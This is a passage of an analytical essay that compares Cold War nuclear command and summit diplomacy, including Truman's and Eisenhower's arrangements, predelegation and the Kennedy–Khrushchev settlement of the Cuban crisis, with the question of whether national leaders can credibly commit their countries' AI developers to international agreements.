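# Nuclear command authority, summit diplomacy and whether leaders can commit their countries' AI developers

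## What a leader needs in order to commit a state

Between 1962 and 1991 the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly made promises to each other about nuclear weapons. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev settled a crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba within days. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. One explanation for such agreements is that each leader headed a centralised chain of command over the weapons, so he could order his side to do what he had promised.

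Whether that explanation is right matters now because people propose similar bargains about artificial intelligence (AI), where no such chain of command exists. In the United States, private companies train the frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable AI models available at the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a US company, working with the US government, builds a system that can automate almost all the remote work humans do. China fears that someone in the United States will use it to push AI far past human level, and threatens war if the work continues. To avoid a war that might go nuclear, the two governments agree that American development will slow down and that China may check that it has. The president therefore has to promise, in a hurry and under threat, that a company will hold back, and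 he needs a way to make Beijing believe him.

### Commanding, agreeing and delivering

People who say that a leader "controls" nuclear weapons may mean any of three powers. The first, release authority, is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons or to withhold that order. The second is the power to make an agreement in the state's name. The third is the power to get the agreement carried out, which means getting crews to ship missiles home, factories to stop making them and a legislature to pay for inspectors.

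An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's vote. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains that the Supreme Court reads the Constitution as giving the president alone the power to negotiate treaties. But he cannot make a treaty binding without the Senate's consent, and carrying it out may also require a law from Congress.

So release authority helps a leader commit a state less than it seems to. He can keep a promise not to fire simply by giving no order, provided he has not predelegated authority by giving commanders advance permission to fire in stated circumstances. Keeping a promise to destroy missiles is harder because it takes years of work by thousands of people. Most proposed AI promises look like the promise to destroy missiles.

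### Four ways to make a promise

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president then ratifies. Ratification means the domestic and international steps that make a signed treaty binding on a state. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept before he can ratify. It can also change the text, and then the other country has to agree again. Mulligan gives the example of the Jay Treaty of the 1790s, which Britain ratified even though the Senate had suspended an article on trade with the British West Indies.

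An executive agreement binds the United States without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90% of American international agreements take this form. The president's authority to make one can come from a statute, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War rested on the president's own powers. If Congress opposes such an agreement and the president's authority over the subject is unclear, it is uncertain whether a court would uphold it.

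Congress has restricted how the United States can commit itself to limits on weapons. A provision in the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, dating from a 1961 act, bars any action under a statute that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. (Until 1994, the provision covered any such limit, whether or not it was militarily significant.) The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that Congress can authorise a president to modify even an arms control treaty by executive agreement, without the Senate's separate consent. Ordinary majorities in both houses can therefore sometimes approve commitments that would otherwise need the votes of sixty-seven senators.

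On a plain reading, this provision would cover a limit on AI-guided weapons but not a limit on a company's commercial training run, which is neither a force nor an armament. A president might then find an AI agreement easier to sign than an arms control agreement, but harder to carry out.

A political commitment is a public promise between leaders that creates no legal duty. A US president needs no one's consent to make one. But a non-binding instrument does not change existing legal authorities, as Mulligan states in general terms, so the president can deliver only what his current powers allow and what he can persuade others to do.

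Leaders can also take parallel unilateral steps without agreeing on a shared text. Each government announces what it will do and expects the other to match it, as President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev did with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Each leader needs only the authority to take his own step, and either can reverse his. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) describes the later George W. Bush administration as usually preferring unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties.

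The Soviet Union's formal requirements looked lighter. Under the constitutions of 1936 and 1977, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, a standing body of the legislature, ratified treaties, and in practice it followed the Communist Party's leadership. Lesser agreements and announcements generally did not need ratification. But a Soviet leader needed the assent, or at least the tolerance, of his colleagues in the party's top committee, who could remove him.

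### Promises that nobody believes, and promises that nobody can keep

A commitment is credible if others have reason to believe its maker will keep it when doing so becomes disadvantageous. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war harms both sides and a settlement would spare them that harm. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it and no one can enforce it. He pictures two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot.

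The version of the commitment problem most relevant to AI involves a state whose power is growing. This example uses Fearon's model with made-up numbers. States A and B divide something worth 1 per year, and both value a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance in any later year. A war would reduce B's total payoff by 2.

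- If B fights now, it expects 0.7 of the stake for ever, which is worth 7, minus the cost of 2. That leaves 5.
- If B waits, A will use its new strength to demand as much as B will bear without fighting, which comes to 0.8 a year. Even if A hands over the entire stake in the first year, B's total is only 2.8.

So B fights, even though both states would have preferred a permanent split of 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. That split would have been worth 4 to A and 6 to B, while A expects only 3 minus its own costs from war. A cannot credibly offer the split because next year it will be strong enough to break the agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight on next year, B fights whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². A fast-moving technology makes the left side large. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong,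 applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligent AI.

Fearon treats states as single actors that could keep a promise but may not want to, whereas *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) deals with leaders who want to keep a promise but can't. Putnam describes a "two-level game" in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with factions, agencies and interest groups at home, and a deal has to be acceptable at both levels. He uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs, formal or not. If a government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification need not be democratic either. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying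 a naval arms treaty. When a leader breaks a promise because ratification failed, Putnam calls it "involuntary defection". An AI company that went on training after its country's president had promised a pause would be preventing ratification, like the unions in the austerity example.

Putnam's main example is a small economic bargain. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control by the end of 1980. In return, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1% of its national product, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. Congress had blocked decontrol under two earlier presidents and went on blocking it. The Germans and Japanese passed their parts anyway, more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have accepted their concessions and done nothing. In April 1979 he chose gradual decontrol by administrative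 action, on a schedule that ran to October 1981, some ten months later than promised. Putnam thinks the promise survived partly because breaking it would have done Carter considerable political and diplomatic harm, and partly because key officials in his own administration had wanted decontrol all along.

Congress was a veto player on oil prices until Carter found a route that did not need it. A veto player is a person or body whose consent a government needs before policy can change; Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, gives the president, the House and the Senate as the American ones. With many veto players who disagree, large changes become impossible. This cuts both ways. A promise that has to get past all of them comes slowly and should then be hard to undo, while a promise that rests on one man's word comes fast, and he or his successor can take it back. (American treaties fit only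 half of this. The INF Treaty needed the Senate's approval to come into force, and the Trump administration took the country out of it.)

### The argument in five steps

The claim that nuclear leaders could commit their states and AI-era leaders cannot is really a chain:

1. Command over nuclear weapons was concentrated in one person, or very few, in each country.
2. This concentration let leaders make promises quickly.
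3. The promises held.
4. Decisions about training and releasing AI models are dispersed among firms and agencies.
5. So leaders cannot make promises about AI in the same way.

The evidence on premise 1 concerns who could actually fire a nuclear weapon. It includes custody rules, predelegation, and permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code from higher authority. The evidence on premise 4 is the law and practice of American and Chinese AI development.

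Premise 2 is harder to establish. Dated records of each negotiation can show that a promise came quickly, but not that command was the reason. Putnam objects that theories based on the "strength" of a state explain changes in foreign policy badly, because state structures barely change from year to year. By the same reasoning, if Reagan had the same authority to release nuclear weapons in 1983 as in 1987, that authority cannot by itself explain a treaty in 1987. Concentrated command might still have been necessary. Useful test cases would be those where a leader had it and could not deliver, or delivered on something he did not command.

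The record of compliance and withdrawal, which tests premise 3, is mixed. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, thirty-two years after signing it, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, in 2023. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* attributes both to a wider geopolitical breakdown. Still, the INF commitment lasted a long time, and a crisis agreement on AI might need to last only a few years.

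Step 5 follows from the other four only if a leader has no substitute for direct command, such as a law that binds companies or a licence he can withhold. A treaty that successfully bound private firms would be strong evidence against that assumption.

"Quickly" also needs pinning down, because a deal can be fast by one clock and slow by another. Three intervals, each starting from the first offer, separate the cases:

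- **To the leaders' agreement:** the day on which both accept the same terms, by letter, handshake or signature.
- **To legal force:** the day on which the agreement binds the states under international law. For a political commitment this day never comes.
- **To completed action:** the day on which the last promised missile, test or shipment is dealt with.

Concentrated command should shorten the first interval most. It has no obvious effect on how long the Senate takes, and only a partial effect on how long engineers take to cut up missiles.

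### Published comparisons of nuclear and AI commitments

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, come closest to premise 4. The first difference they identify between nuclear technology and AI is that governments led nuclear development, whereas companies drive AI and will give too little weight to national interests as they compete. They add that AI is hard to count or observe and moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They still urged President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping to meet on the subject within weeks, and wanted a new relationship between the American government and its companies. Kissinger had been more pessimistic four years earlier because he expected states to develop AI weapons in secret, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019).

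Their account of why nuclear restraint worked competes with premise 2. They credit shared danger, a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb, and weapons that each side could see and count. The chain of command appears in their account only as something each side secured against accidents. If they are right, a president with full command over AI would still lack much of what Kennedy and Reagan had.

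Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a weaker contrast, counting the need to restrict both government and corporate activity among the likely similarities between nuclear and AI treaties. He stresses instead that states are less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they give its dangers a low priority, though he thinks this could change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic about verification tools. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and no comparable method yet detects harmful behaviour in an AI system in advance. That objection applies most to promises about how a model behaves, and less to promises about how much computing power a country uses, since checking those is closer to counting missiles.

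Other writers emphasise whether states want an agreement at all. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the success of arms control depends on its desirability as well as its feasibility. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), compare the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, while the treaty did relatively well. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar basis for agreement on AI will exist until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Maas (2019) looks beyond leaders in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, arguing that organised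 communities of experts can help bring about arms control and that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon.

Recent proposals tend to assume the political will and work out the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the United States and China lead a coalition and become the first members of its governing council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the countries signing see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war looked in the 1960s, and cites a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures in both countries. Those signatures are weak evidence of what the two presidents believe. The same paper puts the American lead over China at around seven months and warns that incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap, which is Fearon's problem of shifting power again.

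*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the objection that companies, not Washington, build American AI. It replies in part that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level, as an extension of American state power, even though a private laboratory, Google DeepMind, had built it. This perception makes an American president's position worse in one respect. Putnam noted that outsiders may struggle to tell a leader who broke his word from one whose country would not let him keep it. If Beijing already sees American companies as arms of the state, it may read a company's refusal to stop as the president's own decision.

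## How control of nuclear weapons was centralised, 1945 to 1962

When the United States used nuclear weapons in August 1945, the president had less direct control over them than later presidents would. On 25 July Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had approved a strike order drafted by General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project. Under the order, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, the air force was to drop further bombs on the listed targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody had to seek President Harry Truman's approval for each one. Truman had agreed informally to a plan already under way and never approved the order in writing, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". The United States had also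 promised Britain in 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone else without British consent.

The first premise, that command was concentrated in one person or very few, was therefore not yet true in 1945. American presidents concentrated command over the next seventeen years, but they left gaps, some of them deliberate.

### The order of 10 August 1945

The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, in a memo that his project had gained four days in manufacture and that the next bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote by hand on the memo that no one was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman told the cabinet the same day that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing, because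 the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible (Wellerstein, 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*).

Truman's reasons for stepping in at that point are partly a matter of interpretation. According to a summary of his book by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman realised only after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city rather than a military installation, and that he had no warning of a second bomb. If Wellerstein is right, Truman took control because events under the existing arrangement had twice surprised him.

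Truman had reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself, but he had not renounced them. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British report that portrays him considering a third atomic attack hours before he received Japan's surrender. Marshall's note covered only the dropping of bombs and left Groves free to go on making them.

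### Civilian custody and NSC-30

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the president a practical means of controlling atomic weapons. It created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to produce the weapons and keep them unless the president directed it to transfer them to the armed forces. The act did not specify who could order their use. But the armed forces could not use them without a transfer, so Truman had control as long as he refused to order one.

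The gap in the law bothered the military. In May 1948, nearly three years after Hiroshima, the United States still had no written rule on who could authorise an atomic attack. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked the National Security Council that month who had this power, and listed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, acting on their own initiative, as one possibility. State Department officials replied that the question had never officially come before them.

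That July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked Truman for custody of the entire stockpile. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the meeting from the diary of David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Forrestal argued that divided control risked "mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack. He also said that crews needed to handle a weapon before they fought with it, that the military could disperse the bombs where it would need them, and that its experience would improve new designs. Lilienthal replied that civilian control was a question of principle as well as technical skill. Truman told the officers present that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had turned Forrestal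 down.

The National Security Council answered Royall in September 1948 with a paper known as NSC-30, which concluded that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war, when he thought a decision was required. The council's staff avoided any promise of restraint because they feared that even slight Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the bomb might invite an attack. Truman approved the paper tacitly. There was still no statute giving him this authority, although the White House announced in November 1950, during the Korean War, that "by law" only the president could authorise use. *The President and the Bomb* points out that the announcement was wrong.

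### The armed forces take possession

Truman never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons, which were sent to Guam from 1951. In September 1952, however, he approved a procedure that gave the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons overseas and of as many at home as readiness required. It also provided that the president would authorise the secretary of defense to use them. The president had previously guarded against unauthorised use by keeping the weapons from the armed forces, but he now relied on them to follow the rule that holding a weapon did not confer permission to use it.

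President Dwight Eisenhower moved far more weapons into military custody than Truman had, for two reasons. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core that the commission could store separately, but newer designs had the core sealed inside. Eisenhower's government also worried more about a surprise attack, which would leave no time to collect weapons from a civilian depot. When he left office in January 1961, the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the military held about 90% of them. According to an S-USIH review of Wellerstein's book, full civilian control had already ended under Truman, while the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons continued.

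### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem behind these disputes the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Forrestal was arguing for "always" when he warned in 1948 of failure to act, and Truman was arguing for "never" when he refused to treat the bomb like a rifle or a cannon.

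Measures that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons usually make retaliation harder to guarantee, and vice versa. If only the president can order a nuclear strike, a rogue general has no authority to start a war. But an enemy may then be able to prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, which gives it a reason to strike there first. The president can remove that incentive by allowing certain commanders to fire if he is dead or out of reach, but one of them might wrongly conclude that those conditions have been met. This is why the US government insisted on sole presidential authority and also delegated some of it in advance.

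In his 1983 study of nuclear command, Paul Bracken compared the president more to a safety catch that stops other triggers from firing than to a trigger. The comparison fits the question of commitment fairly well, because most of what a leader promises in a crisis is that his side will hold back.

### Eisenhower's predelegation

In 1956, Eisenhower's National Security Council adopted the principle that the president would decide any advance authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons (The President and the Bomb, *NSC 5602/1*). Burr (2001) traces the first such decisions to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved rules for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. A draft from February 1957 limited commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary, and required them to report any use to the president immediately (The President and the Bomb, summary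 of *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, draft).

Eisenhower signed an authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959, which by then covered other kinds of attack as well as air raids. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes one condition, that "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the responsible defence officials. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force. One passage covers what happens if a nuclear attack has occurred on the United States, officers have authenticated it by procedures the president approved, and no one can reach the Joint Chiefs. Officials have withheld the words that show what the commander could do next. The department's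 parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his retaliatory aircrews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command this permission would spread. According to the record of a discussion published by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret documents declassified, he wanted no commander to pass it to a lower one, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific forces as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later reported that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had given his subordinates similar authority anyway, for the times when they lost contact with him. Felt himself lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day.

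President John F. Kennedy inherited the arrangement. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Top commanders nevertheless held advance authority to use nuclear weapons during the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), and the documents suggest that both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept it in force.

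In a legal sense predelegation left presidential authority whole, because every permission still came from the president. In practice it weakened his ability to promise restraint, though probably not by much. The conditions visible in the released texts mostly concern an attack that has already begun. A president could still promise not to strike first and expect his commanders to comply, unless one of them mistook an accident or a failed telephone line for the start of a war. (Scott Sagan later documented several failures of control during the Cuban crisis that make such a mistake easier to imagine.)

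### Locks on the weapons

By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Western Europe, and allied forces had some of them on their own aircraft and missiles, with only a few American guards. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year came back alarmed. In June 1962 Kennedy decided in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160) to install permissive action links on the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

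Because higher authority kept the codes, the links again prevented the people next to a weapon from using it by themselves, as civilian custody of the stockpile had under Truman. The links also let the military keep its weapons dispersed and ready. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, credits them with preventing unauthorised use since the 1960s.

But a crew that never received the code for its permissive action links could not fire when it should, and not all the services welcomed the devices. American missile submarines did not have them during the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, a president could order locks and an organisation several levels below him could make them ineffective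 because it preferred speed.

### The Soviet side

Outsiders know much less about Soviet arrangements than about American ones, and much of that knowledge comes from officers' recollections and a few released orders. At first the ministry that built Soviet warheads also looked after them. By the early 1960s a special directorate of the Defence Ministry had taken over and kept the warheads apart from the missile and bomber units that would have delivered them. Soviet leaders thus relied on physical separation for longer than the Americans did, and accepted that their forces would take longer to get ready.

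In the Soviet Union, authority to use nuclear weapons lay, at least formally, with a committee. "The President and the Bomb" contrasts the American system with one in which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, delegated the power to the military. (The Politburo was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, but was separate from the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which ratified treaties.) Nikita Khrushchev dominated the committee, and he took his plan to station missiles in Cuba to its members in May 1962. But a majority of the committee had tried to remove him in 1957, and he had no independent standing comparable to an American president's fixed term and constitutional office. The idea of one person controlling nuclear weapons therefore fits the American case better than the Soviet one. Who controlled the Soviet weapons became an urgent question again during the attempted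 coup of 1991.

The best-documented possible case of Soviet predelegation concerns General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. He had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading army as well as longer-range missiles that could hit American cities. In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said that Khrushchev had told Pliyev in person that he could use the short-range weapons if the Americans invaded and he could not contact Moscow. The Defence Ministry drafted a written version of this permission in September 1962, but the minister never signed it. Some historians doubt that the oral permission was a valid order.

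Moscow withdrew whatever authority Pliyev had to use nuclear weapons. On 22 October it ordered him to resist an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones, and on 27 October it expressly forbade him to use any nuclear weapon, including short-range ones, without its approval. The permission he reportedly had resembles Eisenhower's instructions of 1959, since both depended on an attack and on lost contact with the capital. Two governments with very different constitutions had faced the same "always" problem. The withdrawal matters more to whether leaders can commit their countries, because it suggests that a leader who can still reach commanders can cancel their delegated authority within a day or so.

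### American sole authority in 2026

The president still decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that he can ask his military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement or Congress's, and neither can overrule him. In an emergency he would join a conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others. He would choose from prepared plans in a case that a military aide carries near him, and identify himself with codes on a card. Some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. About 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this authority, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications.

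Officers must carry out only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. No other legal barrier prevents a president from using nuclear weapons first.

The source of the authority is less settled. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition beginning with NSC-30, and Wellerstein's history supports that reading, since the constitutional argument appeared only later. If presidents created the rule by directive, a president can change it the same way, and Congress has a better claim to limit it by law. If the Constitution assigns the power, a court might strike down such a law.

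The war with Iran that began in February 2026 revived the argument. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued that President Donald Trump shows psychological characteristics that could lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely. This is two critics' judgement of one man, and Dumbacher quotes Trump telling the United Nations "we just can't ever use them". Dumbacher also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

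The bills before Congress would restrict first use and leave the president free to retaliate:

- **A declaration of war.** Under the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), the government could spend no money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. A strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. It is not obvious whether missiles still in flight would qualify.
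- **A certificate of legality.** Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), the secretary of defense would have to certify to congressional leaders, within the seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was valid and legal. The sponsor exempts declared wars, retaliation, and cases where warning systems have detected a missile on its way. Congressional leaders would receive the certificate but would have no vote. The secretary could block a strike by refusing to sign, although a president can dismiss a secretary.
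- **No first use.** Two further bills, H.R. 2603 and S. 1219, would make it American policy not to use nuclear weapons first.

The Congressional Research Service also lists H.R. 8902, which would require notice to Congress before a strike without a declaration of war, but its sponsor introduced it in September 2022, in an earlier Congress, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8902*. None of the current bills looks close to passing. The House version of the declaration-of-war bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Congress has struggled to restrain even the conventional war with Iran. In November 2026 the Senate rejected, by 48 votes to 51, a House resolution to withdraw American forces from it, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

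### What release authority leaves out

The president can order the use of every American warhead but cannot, on his own authority, build or pay for new ones or commit the country by treaty to dismantling them. A semi-autonomous agency of the Energy Department is responsible for modernising warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces, which cites an estimate of $946 billion to operate and modernise American nuclear forces over ten years. Congress approves that money and attaches conditions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* describes how, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress changed several laws on nuclear forces and how the government acquires them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Congress also funds the agencies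 that negotiate agreements and verify compliance, and it can oversee political commitments that the Senate does not vote on.

Moving weapons falls somewhere in between. A commander in chief can order his forces to take missiles out of a country or keep bombers on the ground without a new law, though he may have to placate allies. This is ordinary military command, the same authority he has over tanks. So when a leader settles a crisis by withdrawing nuclear weapons, his authority to order their use may have played little part.

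One promise about AI depends on a leader's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. In 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, notes that American policy already ruled out handing the decision to a machine. Each leader could keep the promise by instructing his own forces, and no AI company had to give anything up. In November 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the promise.

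## Kennedy and Khrushchev, October 1962 to 1964

On 16 October 1962, aides told President Kennedy that reconnaissance photographs showed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He kept the news among senior officials for six days while a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), debated whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. A month later, Kennedy (1962) defended the silence in *The President's News Conference*, saying an early leak might have been a disaster because he had not yet settled his response or consulted any ally.

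Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis in two days, mostly by letter. Their settlement is the best support for the idea that powerful leaders can commit their countries quickly. But several of their promises depended on people neither man commanded.

### The public bargain and the private one

On the evening of 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, of weapons bound for Cuba, and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. He said the United States would treat any missile fired from Cuba as an attack by the Soviet Union. In effect he was holding Khrushchev responsible for whatever Soviet officers on the island did. In the letter he sent with the speech, *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, Kennedy wrote that his greatest concern had been that Moscow might misjudge American determination.

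Khrushchev made his first offer on 26 October in a long private letter, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He would declare that Soviet ships were carrying no arms to Cuba, and Kennedy would declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support an invasion. Khrushchev did not explicitly promise to remove the missiles, but wrote that Cuba would then no longer need Soviet "military specialists" and that the question of armaments would look different. He also thought that Cuba's leader would demobilise, though he wrote "I am not speaking for Fidel Castro", and this guess turned out to be the weakest part of the offer.

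The next day Khrushchev sent a second letter, this time in public, and added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiters, nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey within range of Soviet cities. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show Kennedy's advisers trying to work out which letter was the real offer. In the traditional story, as History News Network tells it, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, suggested accepting the first letter. The president's public reply did so, offering to lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion if the Soviets stopped work on the sites and removed the weapons under United Nations supervision.

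President Kennedy privately accepted the terms of Khrushchev's second letter as well. That evening Robert Kennedy asked the Soviet ambassador to meet him alone. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Kennedy began with an American reconnaissance plane lost over Cuba that day. Kennedy said the military wanted permission to shoot back and some of the generals were "itching for a fight". When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if that was the only obstacle, but would need four or five months and could say nothing about it in public. NATO's council had formally approved the Turkish bases, and the president would damage the alliance if he announced on his own that he was closing them. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, called this a request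 and not an ultimatum, and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

Khrushchev had told the party's Presidium on 25 October that he was ready to withdraw the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade. He met its members again on 28 October at a government house outside Moscow, where Dobrynin's report reached them, and Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance the same day. Kennedy answered the broadcast that afternoon, without waiting for the official text, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

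Khrushchev also wanted the private part of the deal in writing. In his confidential *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that he had left Turkey out of his public message at Kennedy's request, but that all his proposals assumed Kennedy's agreement to deal with the bases there. Robert Kennedy kept the letter overnight and then returned it, but he confirmed the promise orally. According to Dobrynin's report in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Robert Kennedy said that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career".

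### Who knew, and why the trade was secret

Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count nine American officials who knew about the Jupiter trade, including John and Robert Kennedy. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them, although he took part in ExComm's discussions. Nobody consulted the Turkish government or told the other NATO allies. Khrushchev had his colleagues' assent but had not consulted Castro, whose country was hosting the Soviet missiles.

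Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, had warned on 27 October that the United States would lose a great deal if the Turks came to think it was trading off their interests "in order to appease an enemy". Kennedy's reputation was also at stake, with congressional elections ten days away, so he hid the trade. He told the former presidents Eisenhower and Truman that he had rejected a deal over Turkey. He secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had proposed such a trade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, testified to Congress that there was no deal, but Senator John Stennis and others did not believe them.

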